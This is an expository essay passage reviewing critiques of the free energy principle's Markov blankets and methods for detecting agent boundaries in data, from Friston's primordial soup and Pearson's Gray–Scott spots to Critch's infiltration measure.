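*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) examines Friston's original argument step by step. It finds that different papers use "Markov blanket" for two different conditions, one about which variables influence which, and the other about which variables are independent at steady state. It proves by counterexample that neither condition implies the other.

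They also found that assuming away the solenoidal flows, combined with the required pattern of influences, forces the four kinds of state into a chain from external to sensory to active to internal. Sensory states can then no longer affect internal states directly. In the bacterium, the receptors could affect CheY only through the flagella, which is backwards. It is then doubtful whether "sensory" and "active" are the right labels.

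Another problem concerns q, the distribution that the internal states are supposed to encode. Friston claimed that there is always a q, coded by the internal states alone, that makes the free energy description match the system's actual motion. Biehl and colleagues give a counterexample. We could save the claim by letting q depend on the sensory and active states too, but then it becomes trivial, because we can define q as the correct distribution. Even when the claim holds, Friston infers that the divergence D is zero because it has no slope, but D can be flat at a nonzero value.

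In response, Friston, Da Costa and Parr's *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2021) allowed solenoidal flow between external and sensory states, and between active and internal states, but not between the two pairs. Heins and Da Costa work out the equations for this arrangement in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022), where sensory states can again act directly on internal ones. That deals with the chain, but it is less clear that it saves the inference, since Aguilera and colleagues could not see how to connect the relaxed version with free energy minimisation.

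Biehl and colleagues leave open whether someone can repair the rest. They note that their criticisms do not affect models that assume a free-energy-minimising agent from the start. Such models may be useful, but they can't explain where the agent's boundary comes from.

### How rare are exact blankets?

Missing links do not guarantee a blanket, but they can still produce one. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues studied how often this happens in linear systems with weak connections, the simplest in which they could test the whole argument. They found that blankets hold approximately when connections are very weak, because the leak depends on products of two connection strengths, like c² in the example above. Exact blankets are much rarer. Even in a second-order approximation, they require the leaks to cancel or the connections to have a special layout, such as two layers of blanket states between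 inside and outside.

The restrictions on solenoidal flow are harder to satisfy. To remove the flow between all four kinds of state, Aguilera and colleagues had to make the interactions between them symmetrical, so that each affects its neighbours as strongly as they affect it. An organism's interactions with its surroundings are usually asymmetrical, and this asymmetry helps it keep its inside different from its outside.

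An approximate blanket may be good enough for someone who only wants to locate a boundary, since few experiments could detect a correlation of 0.0025. But in this example, the inside can infer less about the outside as the blanket gets better. When c is 0.1, the correlation between x and the surface is only about 0.05. When c is 2, it rises to 0.58, but the leak also rises, to 0.5.

Several defenders of the principle replied. Heins and Da Costa accept that missing links alone do not guarantee a blanket, and give exact conditions for one in steady states with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. In the arrangement that Friston, Da Costa and Parr allowed, the inside and outside are independent only if the products of two sets of couplings add up to zero: the solenoidal couplings between external and sensory states, and the remaining statistical couplings between sensory and internal states.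 Heins and Da Costa argue that this becomes likely in large systems where each part interacts with only a few others, because most of the couplings are zero. They say it is an open question whether real systems are like this.

This argument works best for parts that are far apart. Two variables chosen at random from inside and outside a large cell will rarely share a neighbour, but two molecules facing each other across a thin membrane may well share one. A boundary matters most for these close pairs. The exception that Aguilera and colleagues found for two layers of blanket states suggests that a thicker boundary would help.

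According to Aguilera and colleagues, Friston himself replied in *Very particular* (2022) that linear models describe living systems poorly. Aguilera's group therefore tested two standard nonlinear models and found leaks in both. Each model had only six variables, so the tests don't show what happens in large systems. Conor Heins, who had written the defence with Da Costa, also co-wrote the paper reporting these tests.

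Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues also objected to the step from blanket to inference, even when a blanket exists. That step treats the rate at which an average changes as if it were the average of many rates of change. In their weakly coupled systems without solenoidal flow between the parts, the average motion of the external states for a given blanket state is zero to a first approximation, but the most likely external state still changes as the blanket changes. The two quantities match only if there is no noise and the agent observes its environment without affecting it.

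In 2021, Friston, Da Costa and Parr made the weaker claim that the appearance of inference emerges only on average. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that a population of animals maximises its fitness on average. Even if that is true, it does very little to help us predict what one animal will do next, because its behaviour depends on its own history. For the same reason, the weaker claim gives little help in predicting a single bacterium's choices.

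### A modelling tool or a physical edge?

The objection from Bruineberg and colleagues would remain even if the mathematics were sound. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real edges in the world. They think Friston and his followers often treat the first as if they were the second. For example, Micah Allen and Friston wrote in a 2018 paper that the boundary of a system "can be described as" a Markov blanket, but a page later they wrote that an organism's existence depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket".

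The slide matters because a model leaves things out. In Friston's best-known simulation, particles in a "primordial soup" affect one another through mechanical and electrochemical forces, but he used only the electrochemical ones to find the blanket. Including the mechanical forces could produce a different blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues also criticize other authors for treating the same blanket as a statistical, causal, spatial and epistemic boundary, as though these always coincided, and for using it to settle where the mind ends.

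They argue that defenders can either keep blankets as a statistical tool, which can't settle philosophical questions, or add assumptions that connect the tool to physical edges. In the second case, the conclusions depend mostly on the added assumptions.

The article drew more than thirty published commentaries. One replies that we shouldn't expect a general theory of agents to provide a single boundary, and that relying on extra assumptions doesn't make the result arbitrary or merely convenient. This seems right but incomplete. Once we fix the variables, whether two of them are independent given a third is a fact about the system, and a modeller can be wrong about it. But if we can choose the variables in many ways and each choice gives a different blanket, we need some other reason to call one blanket the agent's boundary.

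Vicente Raja and colleagues make a related complaint in *The Markov blanket trick* (2021). They argue that the free energy principle gets its generality from the way it describes things. If we can draw a blanket around part of almost any system afterwards and redescribe what happens inside as inference, doing so explains little about that particular system. Maxwell Ramstead titled his comment on their article *One person's modus ponens* (2022), after the saying that one person's modus ponens is another's modus tollens, which means that one person may accept an argument's surprising conclusion while another rejects a premise to avoid it. A defender of the principle can accept that nearly everything has a blanket and treat the principle as a general description of things that last, much as mechanics describes both planets and birds.

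According to this complaint, blankets are almost everywhere, while Aguilera and colleagues find them hardly anywhere. The two criticisms are largely compatible because they rely on different definitions. Exact independence at steady state is demanding, and an ordinary living cell may well lack it. Independence between whole histories is much easier to achieve, because it mostly requires separate noise and no direct links.

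But a stone can easily meet the path definition. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa accept that a planet can have a blanket, so they reserve the word "cognitive" for systems whose internal paths also encode probabilities about external ones. A system passes their test if its most likely internal path, given the blanket, corresponds to the right distribution over external paths. As a stone warms in the sun, its interior temperature and our best estimate of the air temperature both follow the temperature of its surface. We can therefore pair each history of the interior with a distribution over histories of the air, and the stone seems to pass, even though it does nothing to stay warm or to keep its surface intact.

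## Can boundaries be found in data?

If even a stone can have a blanket, someone who records thousands of moving particles needs, beyond the definition, a procedure for picking out a few useful boundaries and a way to check that those boundaries separate the inside from the outside. Researchers have proposed several such procedures since 2013, but they have rarely checked the boundaries these procedures find.

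### A blanket from a table of contacts

In *Life as we know it* (2013), Friston tried out a procedure on a simulated "primordial soup" of 128 particles. Each particle has a position, a velocity and three "electrochemical" numbers that fluctuate chaotically. Particles affect one another's electrochemistry only when they are within one unit of distance. They repel each other strongly at close range, attract each other weakly when their electrochemical states match, and feel a general pull towards the centre. Bruineberg and colleagues later questioned this choice of forces. A randomly chosen third of the particles cannot influence the electrochemistry of the others.

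After 2,048 simulated seconds, Friston looked for a blanket in four steps:

1. Make a table A with a row and a column for each particle. Enter a 1 wherever one particle could influence another at any time in the last 256 seconds, and a 0 elsewhere.
2. Compute B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA, where Aᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. The three terms pick out a particle's children, its parents and its children's other parents, which together make up Pearl's blanket.
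3. Find the principal eigenvector of B, a list that gives each particle a score. One can calculate it by giving every particle a score of 1, replacing each score with the sum of the scores of the particles linked to it in B, rescaling, and repeating until the scores settle. Particles in the most interconnected cluster end up with the highest scores.
4. Count the eight highest-scoring particles as internal and the particles that B links to them as the blanket. Blanket particles are sensory if external particles influence them, and active if not.

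If neighbouring particles influence each other, this blanket is two particles thick, because a particle's neighbours are its parents and children, and its neighbours' neighbours are its children's other parents.

In the simulation, the internal particles clustered together, surrounded by the blanket. Active particles lay beneath the sensory ones, much as a cell's internal skeleton supports its membrane. Friston tried to predict the motion of each of the 82 external particles from the electrochemistry of the internal ones. He then repeated the analysis with the external motion reversed in time, which destroys any real connection. The predictions for five external particles scored higher than the best prediction in the reversed data, and he put the probability of this happening by chance at about 0.0005.

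This is evidence that the inside carried information about the outside, but not that a blanket separated them, because Friston's analysis did not hold the states in between fixed.

He also stopped chosen particles from influencing the electrochemistry of their neighbours. The structure fell apart whether he did this to the sensory, active or internal particles, and he took this as a sign of autopoiesis. But these particles attract each other when their electrochemistry matches, so cutting the electrochemical links also weakens the force that holds a cluster together. Cutting the same links in a tight cluster elsewhere in the soup would show whether the collapse depended on the blanket.

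Biehl objects that the choice of eight internal particles is arbitrary and that the procedure always finds exactly one entity, whether or not the soup contains any. He also points out that nothing connects the blanket at one moment with the blanket at the next. Suppose the soup contains two separate clusters, and the first is slightly more interconnected, so the highest scores all belong to it. If its links weaken a little while those of the second strengthen, all eight internal particles will be in the second cluster, although nothing has travelled between them. Friston's procedure would treat this as one entity continuing through time. It also has no rule for what happens when two entities collide.

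### Carrying information into the future

In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) start from persistence over time, proposing that an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. They want a method that people could use on another planet without knowing what life there looks like, so they don't rely on membranes or reproduction.

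Let S be the present state of a candidate, E the present state of its environment, and S′ the candidate's next state. Everything the present can tell us about S′ is I(S, E; S′), the mutual information between the two present states together and the next one. We can split this total in two ways:

- I(S, E; S′) = I(S; S′) + I(E; S′ | S)
- I(S, E; S′) = I(E; S′) + I(S; S′ | E)

The organismal form of individuality uses I(S; S′), which measures how well the candidate's state predicts its future state. The colonial form uses I(S; S′ | E), what the candidate's state adds to that prediction once we know the environment. The driven form uses I(E; S′ | S), what the environment adds once we know the candidate's state. The following toy systems each have two equally likely states, and the scores are in bits.

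| System | Organismal | Colonial | Driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bacterium keeps a gene on or off, whatever its surroundings | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A bacterium keeps a gene on or off, and the setting always matches its unchanging surroundings | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| An ant colony switches between two nests whenever it floods, which happens on a random half of days | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A whirlpool turns whichever way the current pushes it, and the current reverses at random | 0 | 0 | 1 |

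The ant colony shows why one score isn't enough. If we know only which nest the ants occupy today, we can't predict where they will be tomorrow any better than chance, because a flood is as likely as not. If we also know whether it has flooded, we can predict their location exactly. The second bacterium shows why the organismal score leaves the environment out. Its gene setting is useful because it matches the surroundings, and the colonial score would not count that match.

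The scores measure persistence, which is much less than agency. A stone that may or may not have a scratch gets the same scores as the first bacterium, because whether it has a scratch today predicts whether it will have one tomorrow. Krakauer and colleagues accept that individuality comes in degrees, but no degree of individuality implies that the stone acts.

*Community First Theory* (2026) applies a related measure to cells of *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled pond organism. When the population was small and the cells had only recently divided, 97% were strongly coupled to their siblings. In a later phase, with eight cells, 27% had become informationally closed, meaning that their own states largely determined what they did next, although their behaviour still correlated with that of their siblings. Some of the coupling returned before the next division. The analysis took each cell's boundary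 as given and measured how independent the cell was.

Exact copies cause a different problem, because two identical gliders contain the same information and so nothing in it can show that there are two of them. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) observes that measures like Krakauer's avoid this problem because they assess one candidate at a time. It proposes distinguishing the copies by intervening on the system, since a disturbance to one glider need not reach the other.

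### Cell, organ or organism?

Friston noticed that a system can have many blankets. An animal's blanket encloses those of its organs, which enclose those of its cells, which enclose those of their nuclei. He conjectured that living things have the blankets with the lowest entropy, meaning the ones whose states vary least. He added that low entropy isn't enough to identify a living thing, because a petrified stone has it too.

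Krakauer's framework suggests another way to choose. According to *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, a group is an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and if adding anything to it makes the prediction worse. The study applies this rule to simulated ecosystems, where S is the populations of a group of species and E is the total population of all the others. Checking every group soon becomes impossible because the number of groups grows exponentially. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that n variables allow 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide the world into a system and an environment, which is more than a billion for thirty variables.

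The ranking also depends on what "better" means. The total information I(S; S′) can never fall when a group grows, because the larger group's state includes the smaller one's. By that measure, an organ always scores at least as high as any of its cells, and the whole universe scores highest. One remedy is to divide by the entropy of S′, which is the most information that anything could carry about S′.

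Suppose two cells, each on or off, swap states at every step, while an unrelated molecule nearby keeps its own state with probability 0.9.

| Candidate | Information carried forward | Maximum possible | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0% |
| Both cells | 2 bits | 2 bits | 100% |
| Both cells and the molecule | 2.53 bits | 3 bits | 84% |

The share correctly picks out the pair of cells, whereas the total is higher for the group that includes the molecule. But if we replace the molecule with a stone whose scratch never fades, the larger group's share is also 100%. Adding the stone doesn't make the prediction worse, so the pair fails the test for being an individual.

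Several levels can count as individuals at once, depending on how we apply the rule. Suppose a cell scores 90%, the organ around it 70% and the whole organism 95%. The organism scores higher than all its parts. The cell scores higher than the organ but lower than the organism, so it counts as an individual only if we limit the comparison to slightly larger groups. Krakauer and colleagues want individuals to be nested, which favours this local comparison.

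A working draft, *Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), proposes choosing the scale before looking for boundaries. It uses Erik Hoel's effective information, the mutual information between a system's present and next states when we make every present state equally likely. Effective information can rise when we group states together, and Hoel calls this rise causal emergence.

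Suppose a receptor has four shapes. If it starts in one of the first three, it switches at random among those three, and if it starts in the fourth, it stays there. With all four shapes equally likely, its effective information is 0.81 bits. If we group the first three shapes into one state, the receptor never leaves the state it starts in, and with the two states equally likely, its effective information is 1 bit. The draft's method would therefore use the two-state description, which has the higher effective information. The method would then search for the simplest network of parts that reproduces the observed changes, and treat tightly connected clusters with few outside connections as agents.

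In this example, though, the entire gain comes from changing the weights. The receptor is in the flickering group three-quarters of the time if the four shapes are equally likely, but only half the time if the two groups are equally likely. If we group the shapes but keep the original weights, the information stays at 0.81 bits. A scale may therefore score highest on this measure because of the convention that all states are equally likely.

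The draft also argues that natural selection makes the best scale and the best boundary coincide, because systems that last control their own future and exchange little information with their surroundings. It doesn't test this claim on data, and the argument is doubtful for a bacterium, which survives partly because information about sugar crosses its boundary.

Martinez-Saito (2025), in *Defining and finding lifelike entities with a lazy filter*, keeps all the levels and scores each one. His "lifeness" score is an entity's complexity (roughly the length of its shortest description) summed over its lifetime. His algorithm groups moving particles into clusters, and those clusters into larger ones, forming a tree. It updates the tree by splitting and merging clusters as the particles move, so it can track how long each branch lasts. This updating provides some of the continuity that Friston's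 procedure lacks.

Martinez-Saito ran the algorithm on 41 simulated worlds with different forces between particles. He found preliminary evidence that lifeness depends on how close a world is to criticality, the borderline between order and disorder. He used the range of a world's forces as a rough indicator of that closeness, and he presents the study as a proof of concept. The method clusters particles that are near one another, whether or not they act together. Lifetime also counts heavily toward lifeness, so an intricate fossil could score higher than the animal it came from.

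### Letting the parts change roles

A flame constantly takes in new fuel and gives off gas, so it is hard to fit into any scheme that assigns fixed particles to the inside. Friston wrote in 2013 that this prevents a candle flame from having a Markov blanket. Beck and Ramstead (2025) disagree in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, where they allow a piece of matter to be part of the environment at one moment, the boundary at the next and the object after that.

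This freedom allows an enormous number of blankets, and even finding fixed ones is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. Beck and Ramstead therefore prefer the division that gives the simplest description of how the whole system moves, a principle that is not part of the theory of blankets.

Their method starts from a generative model, a set of probabilistic rules that could have produced the observations. For a single object, the rules work as follows:

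1. A few hidden numbers summarise the environment (s), a few more the boundary (b), and a few more the interior of the object (z). At each step, their new values are a linear function of the old values plus noise. The model sets the coefficients that would connect s directly with z to zero, so the two can affect each other only through b.
2. Each observed element, such as a ball or a point on a fuse, has a label that assigns it to the environment, the boundary or the interior. The label can change over time, but an element can't go from environment to interior, or back, without passing through the boundary.
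3. What we observe at an element depends only on the hidden numbers for its current label, plus noise. A label can also have several roles. Burnt and unburnt fuse can then both belong to the environment, even though they look different.

The hidden numbers, labels and coefficients must all be inferred from the observations, and calculating the exact probability of every combination is impractical. Beck and Ramstead therefore use variational fitting, which replaces the exact distribution with a product of simpler ones that they can adjust one at a time. They estimate the labels from the current estimate of the hidden numbers, then the hidden numbers from the labels, then the coefficients from both, and repeat the cycle.

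These updates raise the evidence lower bound, which is never greater than the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data. The bound is higher when the model fits the data closely without needless complexity. Beck and Ramstead fitted the model to each system at least ten times, with 50 rounds in each run, and reported the run with the highest bound.

The evidence lower bound is the negative of a free energy, but here the modeller does the inferring. Beck and Ramstead explicitly contrast their claim, that labelling something as an object makes the observer's data less surprising, with the usual claim that things minimise surprise.

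They tried the method on four simulated systems.

In Newton's cradle, five balls hang in a row, and when one or more swing in from one side, the same number swing out at the other. Friston's fixed method always put the object at the middle ball, however many balls were moving. The new method usually labelled the moving balls as the object and the stationary ones as the environment. It labelled balls as the boundary only briefly, during collisions. In the second most common solution, the stationary balls were the boundary, with the object on one side and the environment on the other.

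**A burning fuse.** The data recorded fuel, oxidiser and temperature at 200 points along a fuse in 200 simulated burns. The best solution labelled the flame as the object, the front and back of the burning zone as its boundary, and both burnt and unburnt fuse as environment. When a flame went out, the object disappeared. Some runs labelled the burnt section as the object, but their bounds were lower. The hidden numbers for the interior tracked the release of heat, while those for the environment tracked the flame's position.

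In the Lorenz attractor, a single point moves chaotically, circling one region for a while before crossing to another. The method labelled the point "object" in one region, "environment" in the other and "boundary" while crossing. These labels describe phases of the point's motion, so the boundary doesn't enclose anything.

Beck and Ramstead applied their method to a simulated cell in Particle Lenia, a model in which particles attract or repel each other depending on distance. The particles started as a random soup and formed a nucleus inside a membrane. Beck and Ramstead allowed for up to 11 objects, and the method used five: the disordered soup, a simple membrane, a more complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept changing labels.

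The cell result leaves Biehl's question about continuity unanswered. The method gave the nucleus a new object label when it tightened, and gave the membrane one when it grew structures like flagella. A biologist would probably say that the same nucleus had changed shape, but the method identifies kinds of behaviour, and one thing can show several kinds in its lifetime.

In all four cases, Beck and Ramstead judged success by whether the labels looked sensible. They fitted the method to each complete data set and did not report how well it predicted new data. They warn that this version can't be relied on for prediction, because it treats every nonlinear effect as noise and the labels soon become uncertain when observations stop. This is a serious gap, since the method's stated purpose is to find labels that are useful for prediction.

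They also didn't measure whether the boundary screened the interior from the environment. The zeros in the model guarantee that separation only among the hidden numbers, not among the balls or particles themselves, and the best-fitting model with a blanket may still be wrong about a system that has none.

### A test on dividing spots

Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, made the measurement that the other procedures leave out. The Gray–Scott model describes two chemicals spread over a surface, a substrate with concentration u and an activator with concentration v. Their concentrations change as follows:

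- ∂u/∂t = Dᵤ∇²u − uv² + F(1 − u)
- ∂v/∂t = Dᵥ∇²v + uv² − (F + k)v

The ∇² terms describe diffusion, and the uv² terms describe a reaction in which the activator turns substrate into more activator. F sets how fast new substrate arrives, and F + k sets how fast the activator disappears. Under the conditions Pearson chose, the activator gathers into spots that grow, divide, compete for substrate and die. The spots have no membrane, but they persist and exchange material with their surroundings, so they look like good candidates for having a blanket.

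He located each spot by its peak in activator concentration and drew its edge. He measured the inside as the average activator concentration in the spot's core, the outside as the average in a ring just beyond the edge, and the blanket as the flux, the net amount of each chemical diffusing across the edge.

Two preliminary conditions held up fairly well. The first, suggested by Friston, is that a blanket should change slowly compared with the states it separates. A typical spot moved only about 3% of its radius in the time the background chemistry takes to settle. But the flux changed more slowly than the inside and no more slowly than the outside, so the strict version of the condition is unsettled. The second condition is that the sensory and active channels are separate. Substrate flowed in and activator flowed out in all of about 96,000 observations of spots, which resembles such a separation.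 This was almost bound to happen, because Pearson defined the spots as places with a lot of activator and little substrate.

The main test was whether the inside and outside became independent once the flux was known. Spots with more activator inside had slightly less just outside, with a correlation of about −0.24. Controlling for flux weakened this to about −0.19. Across three sets of simulations totaling 2,500 runs, that removed 38–40% of the variance the inside and outside shared, whereas a good blanket would have removed nearly all of it.

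Correlation measures only straight-line relationships, so Pearson also estimated mutual information, which detects relationships of any shape. He measured it in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| What is held fixed | Information shared by inside and outside |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 nats |
| Flux across the edge | 0.130 nats |
| Concentrations at the edge | 0.061 nats |

Knowing the flux increased the information shared between the inside and outside by about 73%. The increase appeared in all 20 samples of 8,000 observations. Knowing the concentrations at the edge reduced the shared information by about a fifth.

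The linear test looks more favourable to flux partly because of how Pearson ran it. The two fluxes are almost perfectly correlated, so he combined them into one number for that test. When he used them separately, a stronger correlation remained between inside and outside, but he chose to be conservative and report the weaker one.

He also checked whether crowding, spot size or fluctuations across the whole surface could explain the failure, and none did. Lasting differences between spots did not explain it either, since the correlation remained when he compared each spot only with itself at other times. When he located spots by a different method, the correlation ranged from −0.26 to −0.07, depending on how he treated spots that touched. Flux again raised the shared information overall, from 0.086 to 0.148 nats. The exception was a group of touching spots that he had to split artificially,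 where flux removed most of a small dependence.

### Why knowing the flux made things worse

Flux depends on the difference in concentration between the two sides of the edge, so it is a collider, a variable that two others both influence. Learning its value can make the two concentrations statistically dependent, just as learning the referee's report can make the two coin copies dependent.

Suppose the inside and the outside of a spot are each high or low, like two independent coin flips, and the flux is the inside minus the outside. If we don't know the flux, we can't infer anything about the outside from the inside. If we learn that the flux is zero, both must be high or both low, so we can infer either one from the other. The flux is zero half the time, and the inside and outside then share 1 bit of information. The rest of the time, we can work out both values from the flux alone, so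 neither adds information about the other. On average, knowing the flux raises the shared information from zero to half a bit.

Pearson's comparison with edge concentrations supports this explanation. Influences can pass from one side to the other through the concentrations at the edge, so knowing those concentrations should weaken the connection between inside and outside, and it did. When he sorted the spots into 20 groups with similar flux, the connection was stronger in 17 of the groups than among all the spots together. If flux had been a blanket, the connection would have been close to zero in every group.

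It is easy to make a related mistake with a cell by using nutrient uptake as the boundary's state, since uptake is easier to measure than the state of every receptor. Uptake depends on concentrations on both sides of the membrane, so using it could create a dependence between the cell's inside and outside that a description of the membrane itself would remove.

### A thick band works, even without a spot

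Pearson next replaced the thin edge with a band of the surrounding chemicals, described by its average concentrations and the flux. He measured how much information the inside still shared with a ring beyond the band. Small negative values of this measure are estimation noise. A typical spot had a radius of about 21 pixels.

| Width of band | Around spots | Around empty patches of the same size |
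|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels (flux only) | 0.173 nats | 0.217 nats |
| 8 pixels | 0.092 nats | 0.018 nats |
| 16 pixels | 0.032 nats | −0.008 nats |
| 24 pixels | 0.000 nats | −0.006 nats |
| 40 pixels | 0.004 nats | −0.006 nats |

A band about one radius thick separated the inside from what lay beyond the band. This agrees with the expectation that thick boundaries should work where thin ones fail. Chemicals spread only through neighbouring regions, so an influence from far away must pass through everything in between.

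The same reasoning applies to places without a spot. Pearson confirmed this by repeating the measurement on disks that contained no spot, which needed a band of only 16 pixels. The screening is therefore a property of diffusion, and nobody would say that an empty patch infers anything about its surroundings. The spots differed only in that their connection with the outside extended about 8 pixels further.

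He also constructed a free energy for the spots, treating the inside of each spot as if it encoded a guess about the outside. The free energy rose as a spot approached division and fell afterwards, as one might expect of an organism that periodically loses and regains its fit with its surroundings. But a simple measure of how far a spot's shape differed from the average tracked it closely, with a correlation of 0.93. The chemical equations contain no guess about the outside, and one could compute the same free energy whether or not a spot was inferring anything.

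These tests use averages, and averaging can only discard information. If the average inside and average outside still share information once the flux is known, the full chemical patterns must share at least as much, provided the choice of regions to average doesn't itself create the dependence. Pearson calls that assumption reasonable but did not verify it. The finding that flux fails to make inside and outside independent is therefore fairly secure. The thick band's success is less secure, because two averages can be independent even when the detailed patterns behind them are not.

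Averaging doesn't correct for a poor choice of blanket either. Two fluxes and two concentrations describe an entire edge only very roughly, and a complete record of the chemicals along it might screen off the inside from the outside much better. Pearson's test also looked at single moments, whereas the path definition concerns whole histories, and it used equations without the random noise that Friston's theory assumes. The spots might have a thin blanket in one of these other senses, and Pearson does not claim that no blanket exists.

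## Can a system's own decisions keep its boundary in place?

Pearson's empty patches had a good blanket only because chemicals spread through neighbouring regions, and nothing inside a patch worked to maintain it. A cell, by contrast, uses energy to repair its membrane. Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, includes this upkeep in his definition of a living system. He was motivated by problems in AI safety, but his examples of boundaries include cell membranes, garden fences and national borders.

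The definition has four parts. A living system is

- (a) a part of the world,
- (b) with a boundary that approximately separates its interior, the "viscera", from the causal influence of everything else,
- (c) where some features of the boundary are active and carry influence outwards, while others are passive and carry it inwards,
- (d) and where the boundary and viscera together make decisions that perpetuate all four properties.

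Part (d) is circular because it refers to the four properties and is one of them. Critch avoids the word "agent" because he thinks many living systems are not very agentic, even when they have preferences in a meaningful sense.

### Measuring what gets past the boundary

In this definition, the world is a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. Each state describes the world in full and divides without overlap into the environment E, the viscera V, the active boundary A and the passive boundary P. For *E. coli*, E could be the water and its sugar, P the receptors, V the proteins CheA and CheY, and A the flagella. The four parts are features of the world's state and need not be separate regions of space, which matters for agents that move.

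Influence should travel inwards from E to P to V, and outwards from V to A to E. Friston's equations leave out the same direct links, as Critch noticed after writing his own definitions. He adds a measure of how much influence gets through where no link should be. If a prime marks the next state, the two quantities at each step are:

- infiltration: I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P)
- exfiltration: I(P′, E′; V | A, P, E)

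Infiltration is how much knowing the environment's present state improves a prediction of the system's next viscera and actions when its present viscera and boundary are already known. Exfiltration is the same quantity in the other direction.

Suppose the environment is a fair coin, flipped afresh at every step, and the viscera hold a single bit. One time in ten, the membrane fails and the next inside bit copies the outside coin. Otherwise, the next inside bit is an independent fair coin flip. The two match with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Given the outside coin, the uncertainty about the next inside bit is −0.55 log₂ 0.55 − 0.45 log₂ 0.45 ≈ 0.993 bits out of a maximum of 1, so the leak is about 0.007 bits.

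| Membrane | Infiltration |
|---|---|
| Never fails | 0 bits |
| Fails one time in ten, without warning | 0.007 bits |
| Fails one time in ten, and its present state shows when | 0.1 bits |
| Absent | 1 bit |

If a visible hole opens in the boundary before each failure, an observer knows when the inside is about to copy the outside, and so gains a full bit of information one time in ten. Because the measure holds the state of the boundary fixed, including the hole, the measured leak is about fourteen times larger than it would be if the hole were invisible.

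This approach avoids one problem with Markov blankets. The inside and outside of the surface that showed coin flips stayed correlated because both had copied an earlier flip. Infiltration in that example is zero, because once we know the current flip, the outside doesn't help predict the inside's next state. The system can still learn about its surroundings, but only through the passive boundary. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025) also treats separation as a matter of degree, scoring each point in space from 0 to 1, but in that theory inference is impossible wherever the score reaches 1.

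Critch allows infiltration over a whole period to be summarized as an average, an average that gives some moments less weight, or a maximum. A membrane that holds for 999 minutes and then fails completely for one has an average infiltration of 0.001 bits and a maximum of 1 bit. If that minute kills the cell, the maximum is the more useful figure.

A high infiltration or exfiltration score may only mean that we drew the boundary in the wrong place. If we count a little of the surrounding water as viscera, that water and the rest affect each other without going through the membrane, so both scores rise. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* describes this case and notes that other misplaced boundaries raise only one of the two.

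A low infiltration score can also be misleading. If the outside coin always lands heads, infiltration is zero even without a membrane, because the environment never varies. To distinguish a good barrier from an unchanging environment, an experimenter would have to change the environment deliberately and watch the inside.

Critch says one could add a setting for the length of a time step, but he doesn't think it is crucial. His view would be easy to accept if only the leaks mattered, but perception also takes time.

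Suppose a receptor copies the outside coin at one step and CheY copies the receptor at the next. Infiltration is zero, because the coin reaches CheY only through the receptor. If we record only every second step, the coin at one recording perfectly predicts CheY at the next, while the cell's own recorded state doesn't help predict it. Infiltration is then 1 bit, as if the cell had no membrane.

Very short steps have the opposite problem. In the Game of Life, influence moves at most one square per update. If we take any patch of the grid, wrap it in two layers of squares, and call the inner layer active and the outer one passive, infiltration and exfiltration are zero for a single update, even if the patch is empty. As with Pearson's disks, the separation comes from the way influence spreads. Low leakage is therefore not enough to pick out a living system, and we have to rely mostly on part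 (d) for that.

With continuous quantities, infiltration can be infinite even when the outside has only a tiny influence. Suppose the next inside value is exactly the present inside value plus a thousandth of the outside value. Someone who measured both inside values perfectly could work out the outside value to any number of decimal places, so infiltration would be infinite. *The problem of infinite information flow* (Bian and Bollt, 2025) studies conditional mutual information in deterministic systems like this one. Noise makes infiltration finite. If every quantity follows a bell curve and the noise is ten times as large as the outside influence, infiltration is about 0.007 bits.

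### Decisions that preserve the decision-maker

A decision rule, in Critch's sense, takes the present viscera and boundary and gives probabilities for the next viscera and actions. Forming a memory therefore counts as part of a decision, as does moving a flagellum. Under such a rule, a system might choose actions with nearly the highest expected utility, or it might "satisfice" by accepting any option that is good enough.

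The rule leaves out the environment's direct influence, so it will usually predict the system imperfectly. The description error measures how inaccurate its predictions are. One version is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of the next viscera and actions and the probabilities the rule gives. If the error is zero, the rule gives the true probabilities without accounting for the environment's direct influence, so infiltration must be zero too.

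With this version of the error, the relationship is exact:

description error = infiltration + avoidable error

The avoidable error is the divergence between the chosen rule and the best rule that leaves out the environment. In the example of the membrane that fails without warning, the best such rule gives heads a probability of 0.5, and its error equals the infiltration, 0.007 bits. A rule that gives heads a probability of 0.6 has an error of about 0.037 bits, and the difference between the two errors is all avoidable.

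A low error means that the rule predicts the system well, even if the system decides badly. For example, a bacterium that reliably swims towards a poison is easy to predict until the poison dissolves its membrane.

Part (d) covers what happens after that. A rule fits a system over some period if the rule's total error stays small throughout. Suppose our rule for a bacterium includes repairing its membrane. As long as the cell makes the repairs, its interior stays separate from the water and the rule keeps working. If the cell stops, water floods in, the environment affects the viscera directly, and the rule no longer describes what happens. The cell's decisions therefore help determine whether we can keep describing it as making them.

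This circularity need not be a problem. Critch compares it to a fixed point, a value that a procedure returns unchanged. We can propose a decision rule and a way of dividing the world, then calculate the error over a period, without first knowing whether the system is alive. But several proposals may pass, and some may be trivial.

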